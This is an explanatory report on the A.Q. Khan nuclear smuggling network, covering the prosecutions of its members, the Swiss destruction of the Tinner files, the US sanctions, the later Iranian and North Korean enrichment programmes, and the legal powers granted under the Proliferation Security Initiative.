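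These statements are weak evidence that Libya's fate changed either government's plans. Both had nuclear programmes long before 2011, and both had an interest in blaming the United States for their refusal to disarm. Iran also accepted limits on uranium enrichment in 2015, although it kept a working programme. The Libyan officials' complaints in 2005 and 2006 suggest that it would have been hard to persuade other governments to accept a similar deal even if Gaddafi had stayed in power.

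Still, the bargain did have a weakness, as North Korea argued. Libya handed over its equipment within about three months, and Bush had insisted that the dismantlement be irreversible. In return, Libya received mostly goodwill, which a later American government could withdraw. A bomb probably would not have been ready in time to protect Gaddafi in 2011, given the state of his programme. But a government that already has nuclear weapons would be giving up far more than he did, and after 2011 it would have good reason to ask for guarantees that last longer than one administration.

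## What happened to the people, the companies and the bomb designs?

Khan never stood trial. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pervez Musharraf saw the CIA's stolen blueprints in September 2003 but did not act publicly until 4 February 2004, when Pakistan, under international pressure, forced Khan to confess on television. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

The pardon spared Musharraf a trial in which Khan, a national hero, could have accused generals of helping him, as he later did in the press. The American government had little reason to insist on a trial while it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Pakistan confined Khan to his home, and Musharraf repeatedly refused to let the IAEA or American officials question him, American RadioWorks reported. In January 2009 Khan was still effectively under house arrest, according to The Himalayan Times' *US sanctions against Khan, nuclear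 aides*. The confinement made it harder for him to deal with his former partners, but it also kept investigators away from him.

Khan later withdrew his confession and said he had only followed government orders. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, give this claim little credibility and see it as an attempt to repair his reputation. They think he dealt with Iran and Libya without the government's authorization, and went beyond what it had approved with North Korea. The confession is not much more reliable, because Khan made it under pressure and received a pardon a day later. He died in October 2021, and no foreign investigator is known to have questioned him in person.

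### Arrests and trials

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. Courts in four countries convicted seven of the people in the table, five of whom had pleaded guilty.

| Person | Country | Charge | Outcome | Time held | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Detention without trial | Four years | Albright and Rietz |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Aiding the production of nuclear weapons | Guilty plea, September 2012: 24 months, suspended | Five months | Swiss judgment |
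| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Same | Guilty plea, September 2012: 50 months | About 50 months, before trial | Swiss judgment |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Same, and forgery | Guilty plea, September 2012: 41 months | About 41 months, before trial | Swiss judgment |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Helping to build an enrichment plant for Libya | Conviction, October 2008: five and a half years | Two years | Albright and Rietz; Swiss judgment |
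| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Seven counts, including forgery | Guilty plea, 2007 | Mostly house arrest | National Prosecuting Authority; Albright and Rietz |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Five charges | Guilty plea, 2008 | Mostly house arrest | Expatica; Albright and Rietz |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Unlicensed exports to Pakistan | Conviction, 2005 | Four months, in 2006 | American RadioWorks |
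| Turkish suppliers | Turkey | Criminal case opened | Unfinished in late 2012, with little prospect of a trial | None known | Albright and Rietz |
| Peter Griffin | None | None | Never prosecuted | None | Albright and Rietz |

The fullest official record is the Swiss federal criminal court's judgment on the Tinners (Bundesstrafgericht, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012*, 2012). It also confirms Lerch's conviction by a court in Stuttgart. Lerch's first trial had collapsed after the judge accused the prosecutors of misconduct. He spent two years in custody, half of it in Switzerland awaiting extradition. After Wisser and Geiges pleaded guilty, the South African court sentenced them to prison terms of up to 18 years, but neither had to go to prison.

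Malaysia held Tahir under an internal security law that did not require a charge. He talked to the police there, German investigators obtained a statement from him, and Swiss prosecutors questioned him by telephone. But he never had a trial at which his lawyers and those of his partners could test his account. That is a serious gap, because so much of what is known about the network comes from him. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court could not treat his statements as full testimony, because the file did not show that anyone had formally instructed him as a witness.

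### Why were the cases so weak?

Malaysia had no law against what Tahir and SCOPE did there. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise this kind of trade, but states could not use new laws to punish work the network had already finished.

Swiss law did make it a crime to help someone produce nuclear weapons, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The law was hard to apply because centrifuges can also make reactor fuel, and the IAEA had found no sign that Libya had started to build a bomb. The judges relied partly on an expert from Urenco, who concluded that the equipment was designed to make material for weapons. They also reasoned that a country with so much oil was hardly likely to go to this trouble for electricity.

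The prosecutors then had to show that the Tinners knew what they were helping to build. Friedrich admitted he had realised from Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests that Khan's talk of peaceful purposes was untrue, but he said he had assumed the centrifuges were for Pakistan. Urs told German investigators that he had learned during a training job that he was dealing with gas centrifuges, and that Tahir had told him about Libya shortly before the *BBC China* was stopped. He later told Swiss investigators that he had recognised the work as nuclear only after he left Malaysia. The court called his Swiss statements very evasive compared with his German ones. If his account to the German investigators is true, Urs probably knew what SCOPE was making, whatever his brother Marco said.

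The documents were more damaging than the interviews. Minutes of an October 1998 meeting with Khan and Tahir mentioned buying equipment that could make parts for 2,000 "machines" a year. A diagram that Friedrich had digitised in December 2000, and that was on Marco's computer, showed 5,832 centrifuges connected in a plant for weapon-grade uranium. The South African charge sheet gave the same number for the piping system at Tradefin. Even so, the prosecutors charged the family with helping the weapons programme of "an unknown state", according to the Swiss government's announcement, *Mise en accusation dans l'affaire Tinner* (news.admin.ch). They did not try to prove that the family had known about Libya from the start.

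The Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014) acquitted a fourth Swiss defendant, an engineer whom Marco had hired to design a control system for 64 centrifuges. The prosecutors charged him only with the work he did after 18 June 2003, the day he learned from Marco that Marco was now working with the Americans. They apparently thought they could not prove intent before that date. But legally, the Tinners had stopped helping Libya by then, so there was no crime for the engineer to assist. The engineer had also argued that the government had destroyed chat records that would have cleared him. The judge refused to drop the case for that reason and said that missing evidence should instead count in a defendant's favour at trial.

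Much of the evidence was abroad, and Swiss investigators sent 22 requests for help to 17 countries. The centrifuge parts from Libya, which were among the most important exhibits, were at Oak Ridge in the United States. Albright told American RadioWorks that the Energy Department had shown them to journalists but repeatedly refused to let the Swiss prosecutors see them. The United States did help the German investigation by sending parts to Urenco in Germany, where the investigation's expert examined them. It may have been more reluctant in the Swiss case because the defendants had worked for the CIA.

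The Americans also took the equipment that South African police had seized at Tradefin. In 2007 William Tobey, a senior US Energy Department official, told the South African court that his government would give evidence about the shipment only if the trial was secret. The court agreed, but the Mail & Guardian and a group of free-speech organisations had the decision overturned. Wisser and Geiges made their plea agreements soon afterwards. Albright suspects that they avoided prison because the prosecutors could no longer count on American evidence. This is plausible, although the pleas also spared the prosecutors a long and technical trial.

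### Why did Switzerland destroy the Tinner files?

Swiss prosecutors opened their case against Urs and Marco Tinner in October 2004. The IAEA had given the Swiss authorities a list of two companies and 15 people suspected of nuclear dealings with Iran and Libya, according to Swissinfo. Searches of homes and offices turned up many computers and business papers, as well as building plans for nuclear weapons that the Tinners had obtained through the network, according to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a parliamentary oversight committee.

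The Bush administration privately vouched for the Tinners from early on, and a series of senior officials asked the Swiss government to treat them favourably. In August 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, refused to let prosecutors pursue anyone for working for a foreign intelligence service. That November the justice ministry told the cabinet that the seized files were a proliferation risk, and that the United States wanted Switzerland to hand them over or destroy them completely. The ministry acknowledged that prosecutors would probably have to drop the case without the files. On 14 November the cabinet ordered that everything seized from the family be destroyed. The federal police carried out the order under IAEA supervision and finished in June 2008. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives.

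According to *Causa Tinner*, a chronicle of the affair by Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), the government defended the order by arguing that the NPT did not allow Switzerland to keep the bomb plans permanently and that the plans endangered Switzerland and other countries. This is a good reason for destroying the plans, but not the rest of the files. Marco told the court that the family's accounts were also gone, and the judges found that the records of the family's work with the Americans had completely disappeared. The wish to protect the CIA explains these losses better than the fear of proliferation does. The parliamentary committee found the order disproportionate, and the judges wrote that they found it hard to understand.

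The case survived because the government had not found every copy of the documents. In December 2008 a prosecutor found the federal police's final report and 39 binders of supporting documents in an archive. Other governments and the IAEA also held evidence that the cabinet's order did not cover. In 2010 the country's highest court turned down the prosecutors' request for unrestricted access to what remained, but the investigating magistrate still recommended charges at the end of that year.

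The prosecutors negotiated a plea agreement with the family, and the lead prosecutor told the court that he would have considerable difficulty proving the case at a full trial. Some charges were also about to expire. The judges thought the sons deserved about five years and their father clearly more. They accepted the agreement because they feared that a full trial would end in an acquittal or run out of time, and that neither outcome would discourage others. The sons' sentences also matched the time they had already spent in custody. Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, but the judgment says 41 months.

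### What did the Tinners do for the CIA?

In the Swiss proceedings, the family admitted in open court that it had worked for the CIA in the operation against Khan. Friedrich testified that he made the first contact and that the family signed a contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. The payment was one million dollars. Press reports had suggested an earlier start than June 2003, and some had Urs working for the agency from about 2000.

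If Friedrich told the truth, the agencies' source in 2000 was someone else. His account fits that of the engineer, who also dated the CIA's arrival to mid-2003. But the Tinners were vague in court about much of this work, and nobody could check their statements against the files, which had been destroyed.

Urs was still supervising production at SCOPE when the last Malaysian consignment left the factory in August 2003, two months after his family signed the contract. The CIA may therefore have let it leave because it expected to be able to seize it. That would answer some of the criticism of the decision to wait, but it would not explain why the agencies let the three earlier consignments through.

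The judges refused to shorten the sentences in return for the family's work for the Americans. They thought the family had acted mainly from fear and a need for money, since Tahir had been slow to pay them. That secret work was also an offence under Swiss law, though the cabinet had blocked any prosecution for it. Urs and Marco spent longer in custody than nearly everyone else in the network, including people not known to have helped any investigation.

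### Where are the bomb designs?

The documents that Libya handed over in 2004 came from China. China gave Pakistan nuclear weapons technology in the 1980s, and Khan passed some of the papers on to Libya, an unnamed State Department official told The Washington Times (2008). American officials described them as incomplete blueprints for a fairly primitive weapon that a missile could carry, and thought the Libyans would probably have caused a serious accident if they had tried to use them. Even so, the Americans took the papers out of Libya under armed guard and locked them in a vault at Oak Ridge.

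Removing these papers did not take the design out of circulation. The same official said Iran and North Korea were suspected of having received it too. This is only a suspicion from an anonymous source, but Khan had dealt with both countries for years before he supplied Libya, and he could sell the same drawings repeatedly at almost no cost.

The Tinners' computers held another set of weapon plans. Urs had scanned technical documents for Khan and Tahir, and he told investigators that he copied some of them to show his father. Tahir said a set of data disks with centrifuge drawings also went to the Libyans.

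Investigators can watch someone destroy a computer drive, but they cannot prove that nobody copied it beforehand. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create the gap in a warehouse or shipping record that a missing centrifuge would. Even with help from the police, the courts and the IAEA, the Swiss government failed to find all the copies of the case file in its own archives. Nobody had comparable control over the offices in Dubai or the laboratory in Pakistan. In 2012 Albright and Rietz wrote that the Tinners were suspected of still having secret centrifuge and weapon designs.

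A supplier who destroyed evidence himself would have left the same doubt. When police in South Africa began asking questions, Wisser urged Johan Meyer to melt down the piping system and burn the drawings. Meyer kept both, so the police knew what he had. If he had burned the drawings, the police would have had only his word that they no longer existed.

A full account from Khan would have helped more than any of these searches, because he probably knew more than anyone else about who had received the designs. Pakistan never let outsiders question him, so inspectors could not compare his account with what they had found. But even Khan could not have known what each of his partners had copied.

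### The American sanctions

On 12 January 2009, eight days before George W. Bush left office, the American government announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies from the network. The sanctions barred them from doing business with the American government or private American firms. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) said the sanctions followed a review lasting several years and would help prevent further sales and warn others.

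The sanctions applied to several people whom no court had convicted. The list in Dawn's *US imposes sanctions on AQ Khan, 12 others* includes Khan, Tahir, Peter Griffin and his son Paul, the Turkish supplier Selim Alguadis, and Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban, the SCOPE employee who had helped to buy the aluminium. The Tinners were not on it. A government can impose sanctions without proving its case at a trial, which made them useful against suppliers in countries with weak laws. For the same reason, being listed is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction.

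The sanctions probably achieved little by 2009. The State Department believed that the network was no longer operating, though one of its officials told Agence France-Presse that there had been concerns about parts of it. Five years had passed since Khan's confession, and suppliers who had retired or sold nothing to Americans had little to lose. The United States lifted its sanctions on Tahir in December 2019 (State Department, *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions*, 2019).

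### Were the penalties enough to deter others?

Albright and Rietz argue that the Swiss convictions are a strong deterrent. Their institute had helped the Swiss prosecutors, so they had some stake in the outcome. They also concede that most of the network's members were hardly punished. A supplier who studied these cases would see that the trade had lasted 16 years before anyone was arrested, and would probably conclude that he was unlikely to go to prison for long.

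The money would also look attractive. Between 1996 and October 2002, Tahir's orders brought the Tinners and their companies about 22.5 million Swiss francs. At least 9.3 million of this went to suppliers, and the court could not establish how much the family kept. The court confiscated only about 14,500 francs of these earnings, made up of the contents of Urs's bank account and the price of his car. It also took just under 170,000 francs that had come from the Americans. Fines and court costs came to a little over 190,000 francs. The judges suspected that the family had hidden money, but they gave up on claiming more because so many records were gone and the United States would not help trace the funds.

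These figures don't include everything the family went through. Urs and Marco spent years in custody without knowing when they would get out, and the family was under investigation for eight years. An established manufacturer would have even more reason to worry, since a public scandal or a ban on American business could cost it far more than one contract was worth. The outcome may therefore have made ordinary companies more careful about unusual orders.

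It would have done less to deter middlemen like Tahir, who earned much more from the trade and could move to another country. Malaysia detained him for four years but never charged him, and the sanctions lasted less than 11 years after his release. Khan had even less to fear from a court, because his government protected him. For people in their position, the greater risk was that an intelligence service would recruit one of their suppliers, as the CIA recruited the Tinners.

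## Did breaking up the network slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The answer depends on whether success means closing Khan's network, stopping the countries that had bought from it, or keeping another network from taking its place. Governments closed the network, but of its three known customers, only Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program. Iran and North Korea went on to build far more centrifuges than Khan had sent them. No comparable network has come to light since, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the break-up.

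### Why the network did not recover

In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein worried that parts of the network might regroup. Their worry was reasonable, since most of its members never went to prison and nobody could recover every copy of the designs. But by 2009 the State Department believed the network had stopped operating, and Daniel Salisbury also writes in a RUSI article that the threat from it subsided after Khan's confession.

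One explanation is the network's shape. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing In Proliferation*, described nuclear and missile smuggling networks as stars, in which all the customers depend on a supplier at the centre. If that supplier is removed, the customers cannot easily replace it by turning to each other. Montgomery argues, in a passage quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva, that the networks took this shape partly because tacit knowledge is hard to pass on.

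Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings or manuals. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that it matters so much in bomb-making that if one generation of designers had no successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the weapon. Similarly, when a country builds centrifuges from purchased drawings and they fail, it needs help from someone who has made such machines work, and few such people are available for hire.

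Montgomery used "the centre" to mean a state such as Pakistan, and he wanted the United States to influence such states with benefits, credible threats and clear red lines. What happened in 2004 broadly fits his theory. Pakistan confined Khan, Malaysia detained Tahir, and the trade stopped although dozens of suppliers were still free. But Musharraf had removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001 without stopping the Libyan order, so dismissing Khan was not enough. The suppliers also lost their biggest customer when Libya disarmed, and they might have left even if Khan and Tahir had kept trading.

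### Iran after 2003

By the time the network closed, Iran already had what it needed: drawings of both of Khan's centrifuges, a plant at Natanz and 16 years' experience with the technology. The IAEA and Western governments say it also had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Iran had largely stopped using the network by then, so the break-up is a less likely reason for the halt than either the IAEA's inspections of Iran's centrifuges, which began in February 2003, or the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq that March.

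Iran continued to develop its centrifuges, and RUSI counts at least ten models over four generations. In a 2015 agreement with the major powers, Iran accepted a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment and let the IAEA track its centrifuges and their parts. The agreement collapsed after President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and the agency lost track of the machines, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but no other country had enriched uranium to that level without making bombs.

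Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had just declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The inspectors have still not seen it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April, and Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported a preliminary American–Iranian deal in June. But talks on limiting the nuclear programme never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In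 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). By early December the American navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Trump told reporters he no longer wanted an agreement, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

The bombing stopped Iran's enrichment, at least for now, which closing the network had not done. Even Israel does not claim that Iran is enriching uranium now. But the IAEA, which had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, can no longer say where the uranium is. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still in tunnels at Isfahan. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that material had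 been diverted to a weapons programme. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said later that month that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### North Korea after 2003

Outsiders know much less about North Korea. RUSI says Khan delivered measuring equipment and around two dozen centrifuges, about twice Musharraf's figure. Albright and Hinderstein think North Korea also received centrifuge designs and a list of potential suppliers. *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, a later essay by Montgomery, says North Korea based its programme on the P-2, the better of Khan's two centrifuge models, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009.

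In 2010, the American scientist Siegfried Hecker saw about 2,000 centrifuges, apparently running, at a North Korean plant. That figure is 16 years old and covers only one site. Analysts have since identified a suspected secret plant at Kangson, probably from the heat it gave off.

North Korea used plutonium in its 2006 test, so its first bomb did not come from Khan. His centrifuges gave the country a second source of bomb material, which according to Montgomery has no doubt added to its stockpile.

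### States that did their own buying

Iran and North Korea got many of the goods for these programmes through their own illicit purchases. RUSI compares their methods to those Khan used for Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s. A government that works this way orders particular materials and machines abroad and builds the plant itself. It needs better engineers than Libya had, but it does not depend on a single seller.

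In one documented example, German authorities in April 2003 stopped a cargo of aluminium tubes that North Korea had ordered. The tubes' dimensions suggested that they were for P-2 centrifuges. North Korea later gave American officials samples of its tubes, which had traces of highly enriched uranium on them. The traces could have come from contact with Pakistani equipment, but even then they would link the tubes to centrifuges. Montgomery thinks governments could have held the programme back if they had handled this intelligence better. He also points out that such clues can easily mislead, since aluminium tubes that Iraq ordered turned out to be for rockets.

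North Korea placed this order while Khan was still selling, so it cannot have been a response to the break-up. Pakistan, too, had bought parts for itself long before Khan sold any. When the network closed, Iran and North Korea could keep buying parts themselves, as they already knew how to do, but countries without engineers like theirs lost the chance to buy a whole plant.

### How dangerous was the network?

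George Tenet, the former CIA director, reportedly called Khan "at least as dangerous as Osama bin Laden". Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, which led to speculation about other customers. One was Afghanistan, and Albright and Hinderstein mention suspicions that members of the network had helped al-Qaeda. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba warned that emerging nuclear states were trading technology and weapon designs with each other far more than anyone had recognised.

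Montgomery's *Ringing In Proliferation* took a calmer view. It found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not cut their development times by much, and no compelling evidence that they were set on having a bomb at any cost. In his later essay, Montgomery argued that Khan's help slowed his customers down. The centrifuge plans Khan took from Urenco were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions, and were for a design Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to follow these plans, and Iran and Libya inherited the difficulties.

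R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, doubts that a determined state needs a supplier like Khan. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, 14 of which had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). MIT News reported his conclusion that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons.

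Albright and Hinderstein stress that Khan saved his customers time. When inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes. Albright and Hinderstein argue that even if Iran had received only drawings and a few components, it could have skipped many difficult stages of research.

Libya is the hardest case for Kemp, since it had tried for about ten years to develop a centrifuge and failed. Kemp could reply that Gaddafi was not determined enough, and Montgomery thinks Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as a bargaining chip. But if every failure is blamed on a lack of determination, no evidence could prove Kemp wrong. Libya's trouble with the machines it later bought fits Montgomery's account of tacit knowledge much better. Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years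 depends on the network continuing to provide technical help as well as parts.

Iran offers some support to all three views. It received more than documents, since its officials also met the suppliers 13 times between 1994 and 1999 and discussed technical problems with them. The 500 centrifuges it bought in the 1990s could have enriched only about a quarter of the uranium needed for one bomb each year, so the design was worth more than the machines. But Iran soon found that the design was poor, and it did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, 22 years after its first purchase.

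Kemp's figures make this look like a poor choice. He estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average. But that average can only include programmes that succeeded, and Iran's engineers might not have succeeded on their own, particularly since they were starting during a war with Iraq.

North Korea made the best use of Khan's help, turning a few samples into a plant with thousands of machines. This supports Albright and Hinderstein, because a working P-2 would have spared its engineers much of the design work. It also partly supports Kemp, because North Korea could make the parts itself and might eventually have managed without Khan. Montgomery observes that the countries that seek nuclear help are often the least able to use it. If so, Libya gained the least from Khan's help even though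 it could not have done without it, while North Korea gained the most.

Albright and Hinderstein write that Libya's documents included at least 95 per cent of the drawings for the weapon design, precise enough for Libya to make most of the components with confidence, but American officials called the documents incomplete. The weapon would not have fitted Libya's missiles but appeared suitable for Iranian and North Korean ones. Both countries deny having received the design.

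Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. He argues that governments learned what to look for because the customers used the same parts, and that exposing the supplier also exposed the buyers. Knowledge of the machines also helped with sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer virus that attacked Iran's enrichment programme. Governments gained these benefits only when they acted on what they knew, and they had not done so when Iran bought those 500 centrifuges.

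His conclusion is convincing for Libya, which spent years and a great deal of money on equipment it could not use. It is much less convincing for Iran, which started with Khan's designs and by 2025 had enough enriched uranium for ten bombs. Khan probably saved Iran and North Korea some time, though nobody can say how much, and closing the network in 2003 came too late to undo that. The closure mainly affected Libya and any later customers, though it is unknown how many there would have been.

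### Why has no similar network appeared?

RUSI finds that no network quite like Khan's emerged in the two decades after the *BBC China* seizure. Fear of punishment is a weak explanation, because the courts treated most of his partners lightly.

The UN Security Council and the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened export controls in 2004, and that has probably helped more. Iran and North Korea kept buying despite the controls, which clearly have gaps. Salisbury adds that more information about centrifuges is now public and that more factories can make the parts. Still, tighter controls should be a bigger obstacle to someone selling a whole plant than to a state buying a few items at a time. To supply Libya, Khan's partners had to place orders in many countries, and any one of those orders would be more likely to attract attention today.

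The best explanation is that very few people have as much to sell as Khan did. He had working centrifuges, a bomb design and a long list of suppliers, and he ran a state laboratory with hardly any supervision. He was also willing to sell all of it. A businessman can copy drawings, but he cannot easily offer the help of people who have run an enrichment plant. Most states that could offer that help do not want more countries to have nuclear weapons.

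There are also few buyers. Iraq and Syria are not known to have accepted anything from Khan, and Egypt is thought to have turned him down. After 2003 Libya was no longer buying, and Iran and North Korea could make their own centrifuges. A new seller would have had trouble finding a customer for a complete plant.

There may also be another network that nobody has found. Khan had been selling for about 13 years before the CIA and MI6 penetrated his network, so the first decade after 2003 without a new discovery was weak evidence that no other network existed. More than 20 years is better evidence, especially as a large network would need many suppliers, any of whom might talk. But a smaller trade, or one in digital designs alone, would be much harder to detect. Kemp warns that secret centrifuge plants are also extremely difficult to find, so a customer who built one might not expose the seller.

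Governments have continued to sell nuclear technology in secret. North Korea supplied Syria with a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 while it was under construction. This partly confirms Braun and Chyba's warning about trade between emerging nuclear states, though they feared much wider trade than one reactor.

Salisbury thinks North Korea could become a seller on Khan's scale. It has mastered much of the process of producing nuclear material and has tested weapons. It also buys many of its missile goods from abroad, partly from private firms, and could use the same channels to export if it needed the money. A rogue official would have less freedom to trade on his own than Khan claimed to have had, so the country's leaders would probably have to approve any sale.

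That would make a North Korean network harder to break up. In 2004 the United States could press Pakistan to confine Khan, but no higher authority in North Korea could confine its leaders. They also need foreign workshops less than Khan did, so the CIA and MI6 would have fewer suppliers to recruit. Salisbury expects that a seizure like the one at Taranto might never expose such a network. Other governments would have to persuade North Korea's leaders not to sell, much as Montgomery recommended for Pakistan, but those leaders already have nuclear weapons to protect them from threats.

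## What does the Proliferation Security Initiative allow states to do?

North Korea was selling missiles abroad while Khan was still in business, and one of its shipments gave the United States a reason to create the PSI. American intelligence had tracked the freighter *So San* from North Korea since mid-November 2002 and suspected it was heading for Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). On 9 or 10 December, two Spanish naval ships caught up with it about 600 miles off Yemen. The freighter flew no flag, and someone had painted over its name and numbers. Its captain refused to stop, according to VOA's *Spain Gives Details of Sosan Capture* (2002), so the Spanish fired warning shots and special forces boarded by helicopter and boat. The ship's manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement, according to ASIL's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas*, but there were 15 Scud missiles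 under the sacks.

Yemen said the missiles were its own, and the United States let the ship go. The missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. The White House (2002) said it had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment", because no rule of international law prevented Yemen from buying North Korean missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House spokesman also suggested that Yemen's help against terrorism was important to the decision. The legal problem was real, but the American government also had a political reason not to seek a way around it.

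Even the boarding was open to question. Spain relied on the rule that any country's navy may check a ship that appears to have no nationality. Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, writes that the *So San* was registered in Cambodia and that sources differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. Shipping records cited in StrategyPage's *Potential Hot Spots* (2002) may explain the confusion, as they show the ship moving from the Cambodian register to the North Korean one in October 2002 and to an unknown one in December. Dunne (2013), who used to run counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority, points out in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that if the Spanish boarded only to find out the ship's nationality, it is hard to justify a search of the hold.

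### The Statement of Interdiction Principles

President Bush announced the PSI in Krakow on 31 May 2003, saying that governments must have "the means and authority to seize" weapons of mass destruction in transit. Ten other states joined the United States at the start: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. A professor at the US Naval War College wrote in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that the members seemed ready for bold action when they met in Brisbane, but were much more cautious by their Paris meeting that September. In Paris they agreed on the Statement of Interdiction Principles, which any state can endorse. Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment before it reaches its buyer.

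The text published by the Proliferation Security Initiative (2018) contains four principles. Under the first, endorsing states undertake to interdict weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials on their way to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". The PSI does not list these buyers and sellers, so the states involved in each case decide who they are. John Bolton, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that shipments to rogue states and terrorists would take priority over those to Israel, India and Pakistan.

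Endorsing states also promise to share information quickly, protect each other's secrets and set aside resources for interdictions. The third principle is a promise to review their own laws and strengthen them where necessary, and to work for stronger international law. The last principle lists six specific actions:

1. Endorsing states do not carry such cargoes, and do not let anyone under their jurisdiction carry them.
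2. They board and search ships flying their own flag on reasonable suspicion, except in another state's territorial waters, and seize any such cargo they find.
3. They "seriously consider" letting other states board and search their ships and seize such cargo.
4. They stop and search suspicious ships in their own waters, and can require a ship to accept a search before it enters port.
5. They make suspicious aircraft crossing their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them permission to cross.
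6. They inspect suspicious ships, aircraft and other transport when their ports or airfields serve as trans-shipment points, and seize such cargo.

Each of these actions must be legal under national and international law, and states commit only to what they are "able and willing" to do. Endorsement is a political promise and creates no new legal power. If a country's customs officers could not legally hold a container of centrifuge parts before it endorsed the statement, endorsement does not change that. The promise about consent is especially weak, because a government can keep it by considering a request and then refusing.

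Bolton did not see this as a problem. In Arms Control Today's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, based on a November 2003 interview, he said that participants already had "plenty of authority" and predicted that most interdictions would happen on national territory. Acting there was a sensible way to use existing law, but it did not deal with the case that had prompted the initiative. Dunne considers what would happen if the *So San* sailed again under the Cambodian flag. Spain would have to ask Cambodia for permission to board, and could take the missiles only if there were reasonable grounds to think they broke Cambodian law. For that, Cambodia would first have to write the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, which date from 2006 and later, into its own law.

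### Who may act in port, at sea and in the air?

A state has most power in its own ports, where customs officers can open a container if national law gives them grounds. The search of the *BBC China* at Taranto was a port search of this kind. But officers can seize only what the law covers. Many states require a licence to export sensitive goods but not to move them through a port on the way elsewhere, unless the goods are for a weapons programme or break UN sanctions.

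A state's territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through them, meaning they may sail through if they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists 12 activities that make passage non-innocent, and carrying nuclear or other such weapons is not among them. Most governments conclude that they may not board a passing ship just because it carries suspicious cargo. Some governments believe they can pass laws allowing it. The disagreement matters less when the ship is bound for the state's own port, because the state can make a search a condition of entry.

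On the high seas, as with the *BBC China*, jurisdiction belongs to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Foreign warships have a "right of visit" only in a few exceptional cases, such as when a ship has no nationality. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, an online legal guide, describes this right as a power to visit and inspect the ship. The United States has not joined the convention, but the flag-state rule is also customary law, so it applies to American warships too.

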